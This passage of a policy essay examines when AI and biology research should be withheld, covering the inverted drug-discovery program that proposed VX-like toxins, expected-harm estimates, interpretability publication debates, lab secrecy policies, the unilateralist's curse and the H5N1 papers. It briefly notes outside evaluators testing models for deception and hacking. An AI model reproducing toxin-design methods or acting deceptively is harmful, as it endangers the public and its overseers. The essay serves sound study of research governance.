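Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who studies the brain for clues about future AI, wrote the most detailed reply in the LessWrong discussion. He thought Beren's conditions might have improved matters in Beren's area of work, which was close to mainstream capabilities research, but would not work as a general rule.

Byrnes first objected that labeling an idea hazardous does not settle whether to withhold it. That decision depends on what a researcher says, to whom, and in what setting. If AI still needs some fundamental new idea, somebody has probably already proposed it and been ignored. A stranger who repeats it online does no harm, because strangers make such claims all the time, but a prominent scientist who presents it in a keynote speech or releases working code might do a lot.

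Byrnes then rejected the requirement for evidence at scale. In his analogy, current AI systems are airplanes and the systems to worry about are rockets that nobody has built yet. An early rocket flies worse than any airplane, and for a long time it doesn't fly at all because nobody has invented the fuel. Inventing the fuel is real progress toward rockets, but no test on airplanes would reveal it. Byrnes thought that obscure theoretical neuroscientists were doing the most hazardous AI work in the world. Their models don't do anything impressive, but they add to an understanding of the brain.

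He would also replace the fourth condition, since a result can have some value for safety and still be better withheld. He would instead ask whether capabilities researchers are likely to find and publish the idea anyway before AI transforms the world. If they are, a safety researcher can work on something else until they do. She loses little if the idea turns out to be wrong, because she hasn't spent time on it.

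Byrnes is right that a test on existing systems will miss the early stages of a new approach. But his rocket fuel is the kind of idea that Beren thought people overrate, because no experiment can yet show that it matters. Someone who accepts both points could show the idea in confidence to a colleague who knows the literature and would recognize most reinventions without a large-scale experiment. Beren expected any trusted group that did this regularly to become overloaded, but that is less of a problem for a researcher who has one such idea a year than for a whole field.

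### Two cases

Suppose the interpretability researcher had found that removing the idle component cut the cost of training by only 3%. Suppose also that a chemist has written a program that designs highly toxic molecules. We can apply each test to both cases.

| Test | Finding that cuts training cost by 3% | Program that designs toxic molecules |
|---|---|---|
| Information hazard (Bostrom) | Yes | Yes |
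| Exfohazard | Only if slightly faster AI progress does net harm | Yes |
| DURC definition | No | Probably |
| DURC list of agents | No | No |
| Conjecture's policy | Secret by default | Not covered |
| Beren's conditions | Publish | Not covered |

The 3% finding is a new technique that trains networks faster, so a Conjecture employee would have to keep it secret. Under Beren's conditions she could publish it for two reasons. A 3% saving is hardly a substantial advance, and the finding isn't pure capabilities research because it also helps explain how networks work. For the second reason, she could publish even the original speed-up of a third, unless Beren would stretch his exception to cover it. DURC reviewers would not consider her work at all, because it involves no germ or toxin and nobody could do significant damage with it directly.

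The results for the chemist's program are almost the reverse. In *Don't use 'infohazard' for collectively destructive info*, Yudkowsky gave the DNA sequence of smallpox as a realistic example of what he came to call an exfohazard. Reading it would not hurt him, but he would rather nobody knew it than have people able to find it with some effort. The same is true of a list of new poisons. The program also nearly meets the DURC definition, since the US government counted modeling among the life sciences and mass poisoning is clearly a significant threat. The misuse is arguably not "direct", because somebody still has to make the poison, and in any case the 15 listed agents and toxins included no synthetic chemical weapons. An employee of Conjecture could also post the program without breaking the infohazard policy, which concerns only AGI.

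Conjecture's policy is far stricter than the DURC rules about the training trick, but it doesn't cover the poisons. The policy was written to prevent acceleration and the DURC rules to prevent misuse, so raising or lowering the threshold in one would not turn it into the other. An organization worried about both harms needs both kinds of rule.

### The real toxic-molecule program

*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) describes a program like the chemist's. Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss federal institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, runs a conference on how new science might affect arms control. As *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* explains, an invitation to speak often prompts scientists to think about how others could misuse their work. In 2021 one speaker came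 from Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company that uses AI to look for drugs. To prepare, the company's researchers adapted their drug-design program to see whether it would propose poisons.

According to Tech Brew's *Drug-discovery AI can be inverted to create chemical weapons, scientists find* (2022), the program took less than six hours to produce 40,000 molecules that met the researchers' threshold for toxicity. They included VX, one of the deadliest known nerve agents. Urbina and colleagues reported that many of the others were predicted to kill animals at even lower doses than VX.

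Nobody made or tested any of the new molecules. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review of computational drug design, notes that the researchers withheld operational detail and published their result as a warning. It argues that they showed how easily someone could redirect such a program, but not that any particular molecule was as poisonous as predicted. In Bostrom's terms, they withheld the data hazard and released the idea hazard. The researchers themselves wrote of the experiment that "we have still crossed a grey moral boundary".

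Within weeks, *A different shade of grey* (von Csefalvay, 2022) called the threat an "unreasonable spectre" and remarked that the world already had enough chemical weapons. This is a serious objection to the estimate of harm, because a terrorist who can make a nerve agent could make a known one. A longer list of candidates may therefore add little, although an unfamiliar molecule might be harder to detect. The objection is weaker as a case against publishing the warning, because if the program gives attackers little that they didn't already have, so does news of it, and other companies can use that news to protect their own software.

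The case also shows that the DURC rules did not cover this hazard, even where the government had financial leverage that it lacks over most AI developers. Urbina and colleagues acknowledged grants from the US National Institutes of Health. *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* has since proposed the name "dual use risks of predictive chemistry", modeled on DURC, for the harm that people could do with easy-to-use machine learning tools.

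### Putting numbers on the harm

People could try to compare such different hazards by estimating the expected harm of publishing:

expected harm = *p* × *c* × *S*

Here *p* is the probability of the harmful use, *c* is the share of it that would not have happened anyway, and *S* is its severity. The numbers that follow are invented.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that somebody will use the toxic-molecule program in an attack that kills 1,000 people. Suppose also that in nine out of ten such cases, the attacker would otherwise have killed as many with a known poison. The expected harm is 0.01 × 0.1 × 1,000, or one death.

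The harm to consider for the 3% finding is that developers build an AI that kills all 8 billion people. The finding would barely change that risk, so suppose only a millionth of the risk is due to the finding. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance of extinction from AI gets 0.1 × 0.000001 × 8 billion, or 800 expected deaths. Someone who puts the chance at one in 100,000 gets 0.08.

These two people disagree only about the risk of extinction, but one thinks the training trick is 800 times as dangerous as the poison program, while the other thinks the poison program is about 12 times as dangerous as the trick. Both rankings stay the same whether a chemical attack would kill 500 people or 2,000. The gap widens if one of them also counts the future generations who would never be born.

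The figure of one millionth is the weakest part of the calculation. Nobody can measure how much a single paper changes the risk of extinction, and if the true share were a billionth, the 800 deaths would become 0.8. People disagree even about the effects of past research. Much of the LessWrong discussion of Beren's essay was about whether someone else would soon have made the discoveries in information theory that Claude Shannon published in 1948. Because the share is multiplied by a severity of 8 billion, different guesses can make nearly any speed-up look unacceptable or harmless.

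The formula also omits benefits. If the 3% finding helps researchers make AI safer, it might remove two millionths of the extinction risk while adding one millionth. By the estimate of the person who fears extinction most, publishing would then save 1,600 lives in expectation and cause 800 deaths. A higher estimate of the risk increases both numbers, but which is larger depends on how much the result helps safety compared with capabilities, and people with the same fears can disagree about that. For the person who thinks extinction very unlikely, both numbers are so small that ordinary benefits, such as cheaper research, are enough to justify publishing.

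The calculation helps to explain why the written thresholds differ so much. In the example, the finding has a one in ten million chance of making the difference between survival and extinction. DURC reviewers would not call that reasonably anticipated, whatever was at stake. Conjecture wrote its policy believing that AGI was only a few years away and that other developers were racing toward it. For people who believe that, a rule with no minimum size is not absurd, though it still needs some allowance for results that improve safety more than they speed up AGI development.

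### The dispute over interpretability research

Interpretability is where this allowance matters most, and in 2023 alignment researchers argued over whether to keep publishing it. The argument was partly a reaction to H3, the language model design that drew on Anthropic's interpretability work. In a comment under *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, Lawrence Chan recalled that people in AI safety had worried about H3 on Twitter, which led to a discussion with Marius Hobbhahn. The two of them then wrote *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*

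Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, had long supported interpretability and still did. He guessed that the field was nowhere near insights that would greatly improve capabilities. But if it ever became good enough to help make AI safe, he expected researchers to find serious capability improvements first, and he thought the research would have to be private by then. In his contribution to Hobbhahn and Chan's post, he wrote that with "magic coordination powers" he would create a large community whose members shared their research freely with each other, kept it from everyone else and promised not to use it to advance capabilities.

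Hobbhahn and Chan concluded that the decision depends on how much a piece of work helps alignment compared with how much others could use it for capabilities, so there is no general answer. They recommended showing work with high capabilities potential to a few trusted people and organizations first, and publishing the rest widely. Under this rule, the 3% finding would probably be published immediately, but a finding that gave a speed-up of a third probably would not.

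They conceded that interpretability had produced very few capability gains so far, apart from two cases, but this did little to reassure them. Better tools probably help safety and capabilities in proportion, so the lack of harm may only mean that the tools were poor. They also expected a small number of decisions to account for most of the effect. A researcher who has published five minor results without incident has learned almost nothing about the effects of publishing a major one.

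The people consulted disagreed widely. One thought it clearly good to publish almost everything and considered the issue a low priority. Another thought that proper alignment would require understanding language models well enough to write one as good as GPT-2 by hand. He expected that level of understanding to carry a high risk of massive capability gains, and wanted researchers to start using confidentiality agreements before they needed them. Stephen Casper pointed out that many methods for making networks easier to interpret also make them perform worse, which is a reason to publish those methods. He added that if work is too risky to publish, it may often be better not to do it.

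Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, agreed that the choice of project matters more than the choice to publish. He considered "do no harm" an unrealistically high standard for a field that needs many more people, including some who are excited about capabilities. He would still ask whether a result directly helps capabilities researchers without adding to anyone's understanding of models, but he thought tracing more indirect effects was too hard and too paralyzing to be worthwhile. He said beginners in particular should stop worrying, because a first project without a mentor is unlikely to produce good research, let alone an accidental breakthrough.

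Nanda also defended Anthropic's work on how Transformers function against a commenter who admired it but thought publishing it had probably done harm. The commenter cited Hyena, the successor to H3, as the sort of thing the work inspired. Nanda replied that excellent public work draws many researchers into the field, which could be a huge benefit. The commenter preferred to recruit people through invitation-only workshops, which would attract fewer of those who mainly want to build stronger models. But the workshops would also exclude anyone the organizers hadn't heard of.

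Another commenter saw no reason for special caution about interpretability. In the commenter's view, researchers should publish a result unless they strongly suspect that it advances capabilities, and the same rule should apply to any other research. Nanda and even Soares gave similar advice in 2023. Soares differed because he expected such suspicions to become routine eventually and wanted a private community ready before then.

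Evidence since then suggests that understanding networks helps people improve them. Hyena's successors later worked at scale in genomics. Christopher Potts of Stanford University argues in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that sustained study of attention has led to "numerous fundamental improvements". One of his examples is research on attention sinks, words that attract much of a model's attention without carrying much meaning. He counts as interpretability both the structured analysis that safety researchers usually do and informal analysis by people trying to fix a model. His examples therefore support Hobbhahn and Chan's belief that insight helps advance capabilities, but they don't show that the insight came from safety researchers or that withholding their papers would have slowed anyone down.

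Potts counts these improvements in the field's favor and urges researchers to look for methods with a clear path from analysis to better models. Nanda wrote in 2023 that he would be sad to see a field in which status came from improving models. If researchers follow Potts's advice, more of their results will be like the 3% finding, and some will be larger.

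## Who has the authority to withhold

People who agree on how much harm justifies withholding a result can still disagree about who should apply that standard. Under the infohazard framing, the decision begins with whoever finds the result. Aird and colleagues wrote their rule for researchers to apply to their own work, while Leake, Soares, and Hobbhahn and Chan would have researchers turn to trusted colleagues. Inside an organization, the person in charge may decide. The authority of all these people rests on trust or on an employment contract.

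The DURC policies also begin with the researcher, who has to flag her own project, but they pass the decision to a committee at her institution and then to the agency that funds the work. The agency's authority comes from its funding, so it can refuse a grant before an experiment begins but has much less power over what she does with results she already has.

### Conjecture's procedures

Conjecture's policy, which presumes that training speed-ups are dangerous, is the fullest written version of the infohazard approach. Conjecture classifies every project as secret, private or public. Only people on a written list may know about a secret project. A private project is open to a looser group, such as everyone at Conjecture and at one other alignment organization. Employees may discuss a public project with anybody, though Conjecture still asks them to be discreet.

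The levels apply mainly to whole projects and code repositories, because individual ideas are hard to keep track of. Conjecture accepted that this would make more things secret than necessary. An employee may tell colleagues only that she is working on something secret. If someone asks her directly, she should say that a policy prevents her from answering and explain why the policy exists. People who share a secret should talk about it in person where possible and not write it down.

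At Conjecture, one person, the infohazard coordinator, knows every secret. Conjecture gave this job to its chief executive, Connor Leahy, because whoever runs the company needs to know what it is working on and what it is deliberately avoiding. The version of Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* (2022) on the company's website names other senior managers as his successors. The coordinator also makes the final decision on who may join a secret project. He settles any objection from a member and can veto a newcomer even if nobody objects, although he is supposed to do that only when he has private information about why adding the person would be a bad idea.

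Making a project secret is much easier than making it public. Suppose the interpretability researcher with the training speed-up works at Conjecture with four colleagues. She can make the project secret by asking, and the coordinator needs a good reason to refuse. To downgrade it to private, all five researchers and the coordinator must agree. To publish it, all five must agree again and then persuade a "strong majority" of trusted people outside the company. Conjecture was considering Yudkowsky and the alignment researchers Paul Christiano, Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth. All four were independent of the company but belonged to the community that worries most about dangerous AI.

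Conjecture's employees sign nondisclosure agreements, and anyone who leaks deliberately, including senior managers, loses their job. The coordinator decides whether a leak was deliberate and must explain his verdict to the people who know the secret. If he is the suspect, his deputy judges the case, perhaps with outside help. Conjecture promised to be lenient about honest mistakes and planned to review the policy with all its staff every three months.

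The policy is detailed enough for critics to argue with, which is one reason Conjecture gave for publishing it. Its main weakness is that it requires outsiders' approval only for publication, so they can stop the company from publishing recklessly but not from withholding too much.

### MIRI and Anthropic

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares worked, had adopted a broader policy four years earlier. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) announced that its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that MIRI would keep most results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific safety benefit. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) called this the most extreme response it had seen to researchers' worries about openness.

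MIRI's first reason was that it couldn't predict what its research would lead to. It was looking for concepts that would let people think clearly about aligning AI, and it used two pieces of mathematics to illustrate what it might find. Interval arithmetic tracks the rounding errors in a calculation without making the calculation faster. If MIRI's ideas turned out like that, it should spread them as widely as possible. Probability theory was central to the discovery of modern machine learning, although it isn't enough by itself to classify a picture of a cat. Ideas of that kind might speed up dangerous AI, and it could take five or ten years to find out which kind an idea was. MIRI therefore favored delaying publication, possibly for a very long time.

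Its second reason was that privacy could help researchers think more freely. Some had noticed themselves avoiding ideas because they hadn't yet worked out whether the ideas were safe to share. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would leave the room. The new policy let them discuss an idea with colleagues first and consider its dangers before telling anyone else. This advantage holds even if the idea later proves harmless.

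MIRI expected to have more trouble recruiting, raising money and getting useful criticism. It called these drawbacks substantial but still predicted that its research would go significantly faster overall. Two years later, MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) reported that its main secret project, a search for foundations for AI other than today's training methods, had "largely failed". Soares couldn't tell whether the execution, the theory or the difficulty of the problem was to blame. He had lost hope partly because the work was moving too slowly.

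MIRI was also pessimistic about most of other people's published alignment proposals, so it would be unfair to blame this failure on secrecy. But researchers elsewhere hadn't seen the work, so they could do little to help find out what had gone wrong. Fundraising was less of a problem than MIRI had feared. Open Philanthropy, a large foundation, gave it $4.38 million in 2020, and MIRI held no formal fundraiser that winter. MIRI also continued to publish some work, including Kosoy's on how to reason when the truth may not be among the hypotheses being considered, but warned that its public research was unrepresentative of the whole.

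MIRI has since put policy and communications ahead of research, and wants governments to agree to halt progress toward AI smarter than humans (MIRI 2024). Its new strategy didn't mention the nondisclosure policy, which now has less research to apply to. Later in 2024, a member of its communications team commented on a post by Roko that MIRI was doing much less alignment research than before. In autumn 2026, MIRI was publishing policy memos and giving away a thousand copies of a book about the threat from superintelligent AI.

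Anthropic's position is much less detailed. *Core views on AI safety* (2023) stated that the company generally doesn't publish capabilities research, to avoid speeding up progress in capabilities. Anthropic distinguished this research from "alignment capabilities", meaning ways to train AI to be more helpful and honest, and "alignment science", which tests whether such training works. The statement, still on Anthropic's website in 2026, doesn't specify who sorts projects into these categories or what happens when a project belongs in two of them.

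Many hard cases belong in two categories. Anthropic puts interpretability under alignment science, so its statement gives no reason to withhold the kind of research that Fu and colleagues used to design H3. It counts reinforcement learning from human feedback as safety research but acknowledges that the method has commercial value. Anthropic also has the same commercial motive for secrecy as any other AI developer.

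Anthropic was also cautious about products at first. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research rather than releasing it. It began to offer Claude once the public state of the art had nearly caught up, and has since released models that it described as advancing the frontier. Withholding papers does less to slow a race when the company withholding them is also helping to speed it up by releasing products.

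### The unilateralist's curse

Conjecture, MIRI and Anthropic could each make rules for their own staff, but none could stop another group from publishing the same discovery. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) showed that this causes trouble even when everybody has good intentions, because if any one of several people can act alone, the one who most overrates the value of acting decides for all of them.

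Suppose publishing the training speed-up would do more harm than good, with a net value of −1. The researcher can't observe this value and has to estimate it. Her estimate equals the true value plus a normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. She publishes if her estimate is above zero, so she makes the wrong choice if her error is greater than 1, which happens 16% of the time.

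Now suppose that researchers at four other laboratories have found the same speed-up, and that each judges it independently. If *p* is the chance that one person wrongly publishes and *N* is the number of people, the chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

For five people this is 1 − 0.84⁵, or 58%, and for ten it is 82%. These probabilities hold even if nobody is selfish, careless or biased toward publishing. Each person's errors are as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic, but only the optimistic errors have an effect, because one person publishing is enough to make the research public.

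The model of the unilateralist's curse comes from auction theory. Armstrong (2016) explains in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that the winner of an auction may well have paid too much, because everyone else thought the item was worth less. One of the clearest historical examples of the curse is the introduction of rabbits to the Australian countryside in the mid-nineteenth century. Many people could have introduced them, but it took only one landowner, Thomas Austin, who thought a few would do little harm. A more disputed example is the publication of how the hydrogen bomb works. Until the late 1970s, perhaps four governments knew, and each had decided to keep it secret. The staff of a magazine, *The Progressive*, then worked out the mechanism and published it because they thought secrecy shielded nuclear policy from public scrutiny. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon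 to say whether the magazine was wrong to publish.

The 58% depends on the five people making independent mistakes. If they all rely on the same mistaken forecast of how AI will develop, they will tend to be wrong together, and the chance falls back toward 16%. It also depends on none of them allowing for the curse. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that people wrongly assume the curse affects any group of agents, however they reason.

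Bostrom and colleagues agree that sufficiently rational people could manage it without talking to each other. Each would consider what the result is probably worth if she is the only one who wants to publish it, and would therefore require a higher estimate before publishing. If the true values of results are also normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the best threshold is 0.54 for two people and 1 for four. With four people and a threshold of 1, the chance that somebody publishes the harmful speed-up falls from 50% to 9%, while a result truly worth +1 would still be published 94% of the time.

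Bostrom and colleagues doubt that many people could follow this procedure in practice. It would be especially difficult in AI, because a researcher has to estimate how many others have the same result, and companies often keep such results to themselves.

### When everyone has a veto

The same arithmetic applies when any one member of a group can block publication. Suppose a result is truly worth +1 and all five members must agree before anyone publishes it. Each member wrongly thinks it harmful 16% of the time, so at least one of them blocks it 58% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues count this as a case of the curse and compare it to the United Nations Security Council, where any one of five permanent members can veto a resolution.

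The following table shows how often five independent judges would make each mistake under different rules.

| Rule | Publish a result worth −1 | Withhold a result worth +1 |
|---|---|---|
| One judge decides | 16% | 16% |
| Any of the five may publish | 58% | 0.01% |
| Any of the five may veto | 0.01% | 58% |
| A majority decides | 3% | 3% |

Conjecture's requirement of unanimity corresponds to the third row. The researcher and her four colleagues would almost never publish something harmful, but they would withhold most results of modest value, even before they consulted the outsiders. This can still be sensible if wrongly withholding a result does very little harm, perhaps because somebody else will soon publish the same thing. If harmful and useful results are equally common, unanimity does better than a majority vote when withholding a useful result does less than about an eighteenth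 as much harm as publishing a harmful one. That might be true of a small speed-up that many laboratories are close to finding, but it is much less likely to be true of a new way to check whether an AI system is deceiving people.

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about alignment on LessWrong, favors a norm of deferring to other people's models of the risk. This has some appeal as a response to the curse, because a researcher who wants to publish when others don't is more likely than usual to be mistaken. How well it works depends on whom she defers to. If she defers to anyone who sees a serious danger, every person she asks has a veto. With 20 independent judges like those in the model, at least one would object to a good result 97% of the time, and she could easily find more than 20 people online with an opinion.

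She would do better to defer to the typical view. Bostrom and colleagues suggest, among other norms, that people in this situation hold a majority vote, or imagine one if they can't communicate, and act on the outcome whatever they privately believe. They call this moral deference and sum it up as "comply in action, defy in thought". Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting only the tallest person decide, would remove the bias toward publishing, but they don't recommend it because the group would have no protection from that person's errors.

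It is difficult to choose who should vote on whether to withhold a result. The simplest electorate is everyone who could publish it, but this leaves out people who thought the research was a bad idea and so never learned to do it. For example, a vote among engineers who can speed up training would exclude most people who think training should not be sped up. Including everyone the result might affect would be fairer, but briefing the public would reveal the information. Even a smaller consultation requires sharing the information, which may be the act in dispute.

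Bostrom and colleagues also admit that a rule against acting alone might have done badly in the past. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, and most officials with access to them presumably disagreed with the leak. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this concession against their main recommendation. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successful rebels better than the harmful ones. They add that scholars once deferred far too much to authority, so a bias toward acting alone could have been a useful correction then, but scientists now win prizes for being original and first.

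This reply fits some parts of AI research better than others. A university researcher who can post a paper on her own, and gets credit for doing so, faces little pressure to hold back. The curse is a good reason for her to consult someone first. An employee who has signed a nondisclosure agreement and could be fired for talking is already under heavy pressure to conform, and telling her to defer to her colleagues could suppress warnings that the public needs.

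### Secrecy as power

Whoever decides what others may know gains power over them. Kantrowitz, the physicist whom Bostrom quotes, argued that in a culture of secrecy, access to deeper secrets brings higher status, and ambitious people learn to use it to advance. He was therefore not surprised that insiders saw publication as a threat to national security, since it also threatened their own position. He believed openness would make a country militarily stronger, at least in peacetime, even if its rivals stayed secretive.

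Beren saw something similar in alignment research. Employees with a possibly dangerous idea were expected to take it to a manager, so the people with the most status learned the most secrets and also decided what counted as a secret. Working on a secret project became a sign of trust, and people left out of it could neither help nor criticize. Colleagues were sometimes reluctant to share even publicly available papers.

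Beren also described how a cynical leader could exploit these habits. The leader can make a decision impossible to question by claiming that the reasons for it are too dangerous to reveal. If employees aren't allowed to compare notes, they may not realize that several of them have seen the same misconduct. Anyone who speaks up can be accused of spreading infohazards. Beren did not attribute these abuses to a particular organization, and his essay is one person's testimony, but the policies he criticized do create the opportunity for them.

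People working on biosecurity within effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, have complained that newcomers defer to senior experts, rather than that the experts abuse their authority. Senior experts disagree about what is too dangerous to discuss, and they can't fully explain their judgments without discussing it. Newcomers therefore copy the conclusions without learning the reasoning. They favor a few approved ideas, such as stockpiling protective equipment, and hesitate to explore others. They depend on a handful of busy people, many at the field's main funder, for advice on what they may say.

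Secrecy also makes it harder to persuade outsiders. Good respirators for 1% of the world's population would cost about $40 billion and last only around five years. An official asked to spend that much will want to know which disease could justify it, and advocates may feel unable to answer. Some critics have suggested a written manual on what is safe to discuss, a hotline for newcomers, and a closed forum with clear rules. A grantmaker replied that much of the field's secrecy had more ordinary causes, including a lack of time and a wish to protect relationships with donors. If so, organizations could be much more open without revealing anything dangerous, and they shouldn't let people assume that they are always silent for safety reasons.

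Conjecture's rules apply to its leaders, a written list shows who knows each secret, and employees must admit that the policy exists when asked. These safeguards are useful against an honest leader's mistakes but weaker against a dishonest leader, since the coordinator knows all the secrets, chooses many of the people who know them and decides which leaks were deliberate. Conjecture relies on his reputation to restrain him, but outsiders who don't know what he is withholding can't judge whether he deserves it. Conjecture could address this by asking one or two of the trusted outsiders to review a sample of the secrets and report how many needed to be kept, which would add only a few people to each list.

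### Conflicts of interest, politics and delay

Moving the decision to an institution solves some of these problems but creates institutional conflicts of interest. A university that reviews its own scientists' projects also benefits from their grants and reputations. A funding agency may have an interest in a program it has already chosen to support. The US policies bar individual committee members with conflicts of interest, but they can't remove the institution's stake. An AI company that reviews its own papers has an even larger stake.

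Governments can also use review for political ends, or change it when a new government takes office. President Trump's 2025 order on biology research, for example, gave scientists little warning and no settled standard for contesting the pauses that followed. An AI review body with the same legal footing could become much stricter or much looser after an election. People who think private companies should not decide what to withhold see this responsiveness to voters as an advantage.

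Delay is a more predictable weakness of committee review. Approval of a plan under the DURC policies could take months, whereas Conjecture's coordinator could make a project secret the same day. Researchers can keep quiet while a committee deliberates, so delay matters less for withholding than for the committee's credibility, which may suffer if a rival publishes the same AI result before the committee decides.

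Even a fast and honest institution may have authority over too small a territory. Bostrom and colleagues generally favor deferring to laws and customs that prevent people from acting alone, but they note that national laws can recreate the unilateralist's curse between countries. If 20 governments each decide whether their laboratories may publish, the most permissive one decides for the world. They also warn that existing institutions may be biased.

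The best argument for institutions is that outsiders can see more of what they do. Anyone can read the 2026 biology policy, so critics could complain that it never defines "substantial risk." People outside Conjecture can't object to a secret project if they don't know it exists. The advantage shrinks when an institution publishes its procedures but conceals individual cases, which was Lipsitch's complaint about the 2024 rules.

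### Evaluators inside the companies

A newer arrangement gives outsiders access to a company's secrets and some freedom to publish their conclusions. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it planned to let an independent organization evaluate its models' capabilities and safety. OpenAI has invited outside groups to test early versions of its models since GPT-4, and its *Strengthening safety with external testing* lists deception and hacking among the abilities those groups examined in GPT-5. Whether such testers can publish unfavorable findings depends on the terms of their agreement with the company. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, once said some of its early work was confidential and done without the access a proper evaluation would need.

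By spring 2026 METR had better terms. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) assesses Anthropic's argument about the risk of its models automating AI research. The reviewers had read five passages missing from the public version of Anthropic's report, along with a draft of an internal review, and had received answers to more than two dozen questions. They tried to indicate where their conclusions depended on evidence that the public couldn't see. METR released the original and revised versions of its review together so that readers could see what had changed.

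METR ran a pilot study of the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies decided which nonpublic information METR could publish. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, nothing the companies removed was important to its conclusions. Readers can't see the removed material, but they have an assessment of its importance from an outside organization that has seen it.

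The pilot divided the authority to withhold in a way that neither the infohazard framing nor the DURC policies did. The companies decided which nonpublic details could appear, while METR drew its own conclusions and told readers whether the missing details affected those conclusions. That makes it harder for a leader to avoid scrutiny by citing secret reasons, at least on the subjects that METR studies.

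A company can use its control over nonpublic information to protect trade secrets as well as to keep dangerous details from spreading. METR also needs the companies' cooperation for its next assessment, which gives it a reason to accept a doubtful redaction. Reporting how many redactions each company has asked for, and on what grounds, would make that pressure easier to see.

METR was assessing the risks from the companies' AI systems, not deciding which of their research papers should be published. If the interpretability researcher found her speed-up while working at Anthropic or OpenAI, her employer would still decide whether she could publish it.

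## How review bodies have worked

A review body can take the decision whether to withhold research away from people with a stake in the result, but that helps only if it judges well and early enough to matter. The hardest test so far came in 2011, when the US government asked its biosecurity board to review two finished papers on bird flu.

### The bird flu papers

Both papers described H5N1 bird flu viruses that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. By the end of 2011, fewer than 600 people were known to have caught H5N1, and more than 330 of them had died, but the virus rarely spread between people. Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam started with an H5N1 virus from Indonesia. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison built a hybrid of H5N1 and the 2009 pandemic flu virus. Both groups wanted to know whether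 H5N1 could ever cause a human pandemic, which some virologists doubted. NIH helped fund both projects.

Fouchier described his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011. By that autumn he had submitted his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka had sent his to *Nature*. The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review the manuscripts only after they had been submitted. The board unanimously advised the journals to publish the general findings but leave out details that would let someone repeat the experiments, and the government announced this advice in December. The board had no power to enforce it, but both journals held the papers back. The editors of *Science* asked the government for a plan to give the missing details to scientists who needed them.

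The board's members argued that a virus as deadly as H5N1 and as contagious as ordinary flu could cause a catastrophe, and that nobody could take back the instructions for making it once they were published. They thought the public health benefits were less certain. Opponents replied that health officials needed the full list of mutations to look for them in birds, where some had already appeared. Countries that share flu samples also expect to learn what others discover from them. Some scientists suspected that H5N1 was less deadly than the official counts implied, because mild cases go unnoticed. Others thought redaction came too late, since the audience in Malta, the journals' referees and many colleagues already knew a good deal about the work.

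In February 2012 the World Health Organization brought together 22 people, mostly flu researchers and health officials, who favored publishing both papers in full after a delay. The US board met again on March 29 and 30 to consider revised versions. Fouchier clarified that the ferrets that caught his virus through the air had not died. The board also heard that knowing the mutations could help surveillance, and that American laws on exports and freedom of information would make managed access very hard to arrange. The board voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper, and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing Fouchier's after further clarification. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. Fouchier also had to get an export license from the Dutch government, and he applied for it under protest.

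Michael Osterholm, a board member who disagreed with the decision on Fouchier's paper, complained in a letter that officials had chosen the agenda and speakers to produce that outcome. Outsiders can't easily assess his complaint, but it shows how much an advisory board depends on whoever organizes its meetings.

A board should change its advice when the facts change, so the reversal is not a failure in itself. But Fouchier's group had known from the start what happened to its ferrets. The board based its first advice on a manuscript that had left readers with a more alarming impression, and correcting that impression in public took three months.

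### What late review could not do

By the time the board saw the papers, it could affect only their wording. It was too late to redesign the experiments or ask whether a weaker strain would have answered the same question. The idea that H5N1 could spread this way was already public, so redaction could protect only the data. Even that required a system of managed access, which the government would have had to create in a few weeks while two journals waited. The board therefore had to choose between full publication and partial publication that nobody knew how to carry out.

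Late review still had some effect. Kawaoka's paper took about nine months to appear, and flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in similar work, but the pause lasted a year. The first US policy on dual-use research of concern also came out on the first day of the board's March meeting.

Reviewers who start earlier don't yet know what an experiment will find. The Australians who made a deadlier mouse virus did so by accident, and a committee that read their proposal might reasonably have approved it. Review therefore has to happen at least twice, once when people can still change the project and again when they know the result. The second review matters more for AI research. The interpretability researcher's proposal, for example, would have described a study of how networks store information and would not have mentioned faster training.

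### University committees since 2014

Since the 2014 policy took effect, universities have had to maintain institutional review entities (IREs), which were supposed to catch projects earlier. Their record is hard to judge because the government has not published a regular count of the projects they flag. The federal panel that reviewed the most dangerous pathogen work under the 2017 guidance considered only three projects in its first four years.

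Some universities counted the work that the stricter 2024 policy would affect. In Bohn, Betteken and colleagues' *Category 1 and Category 2 Research* (2025), a set of presentations for university research offices, Penn State reported eight projects, half of them federally funded, and Cornell reported 22 research groups that worked with relevant agents. The two figures aren't directly comparable because one counts projects and the other counts groups. Both cover work that needed a closer look, which may not have been dangerous. Low numbers could mean that few experiments are worrying or that investigators fail to refer them. An outsider can't tell which without seeing the cases that committees cleared.

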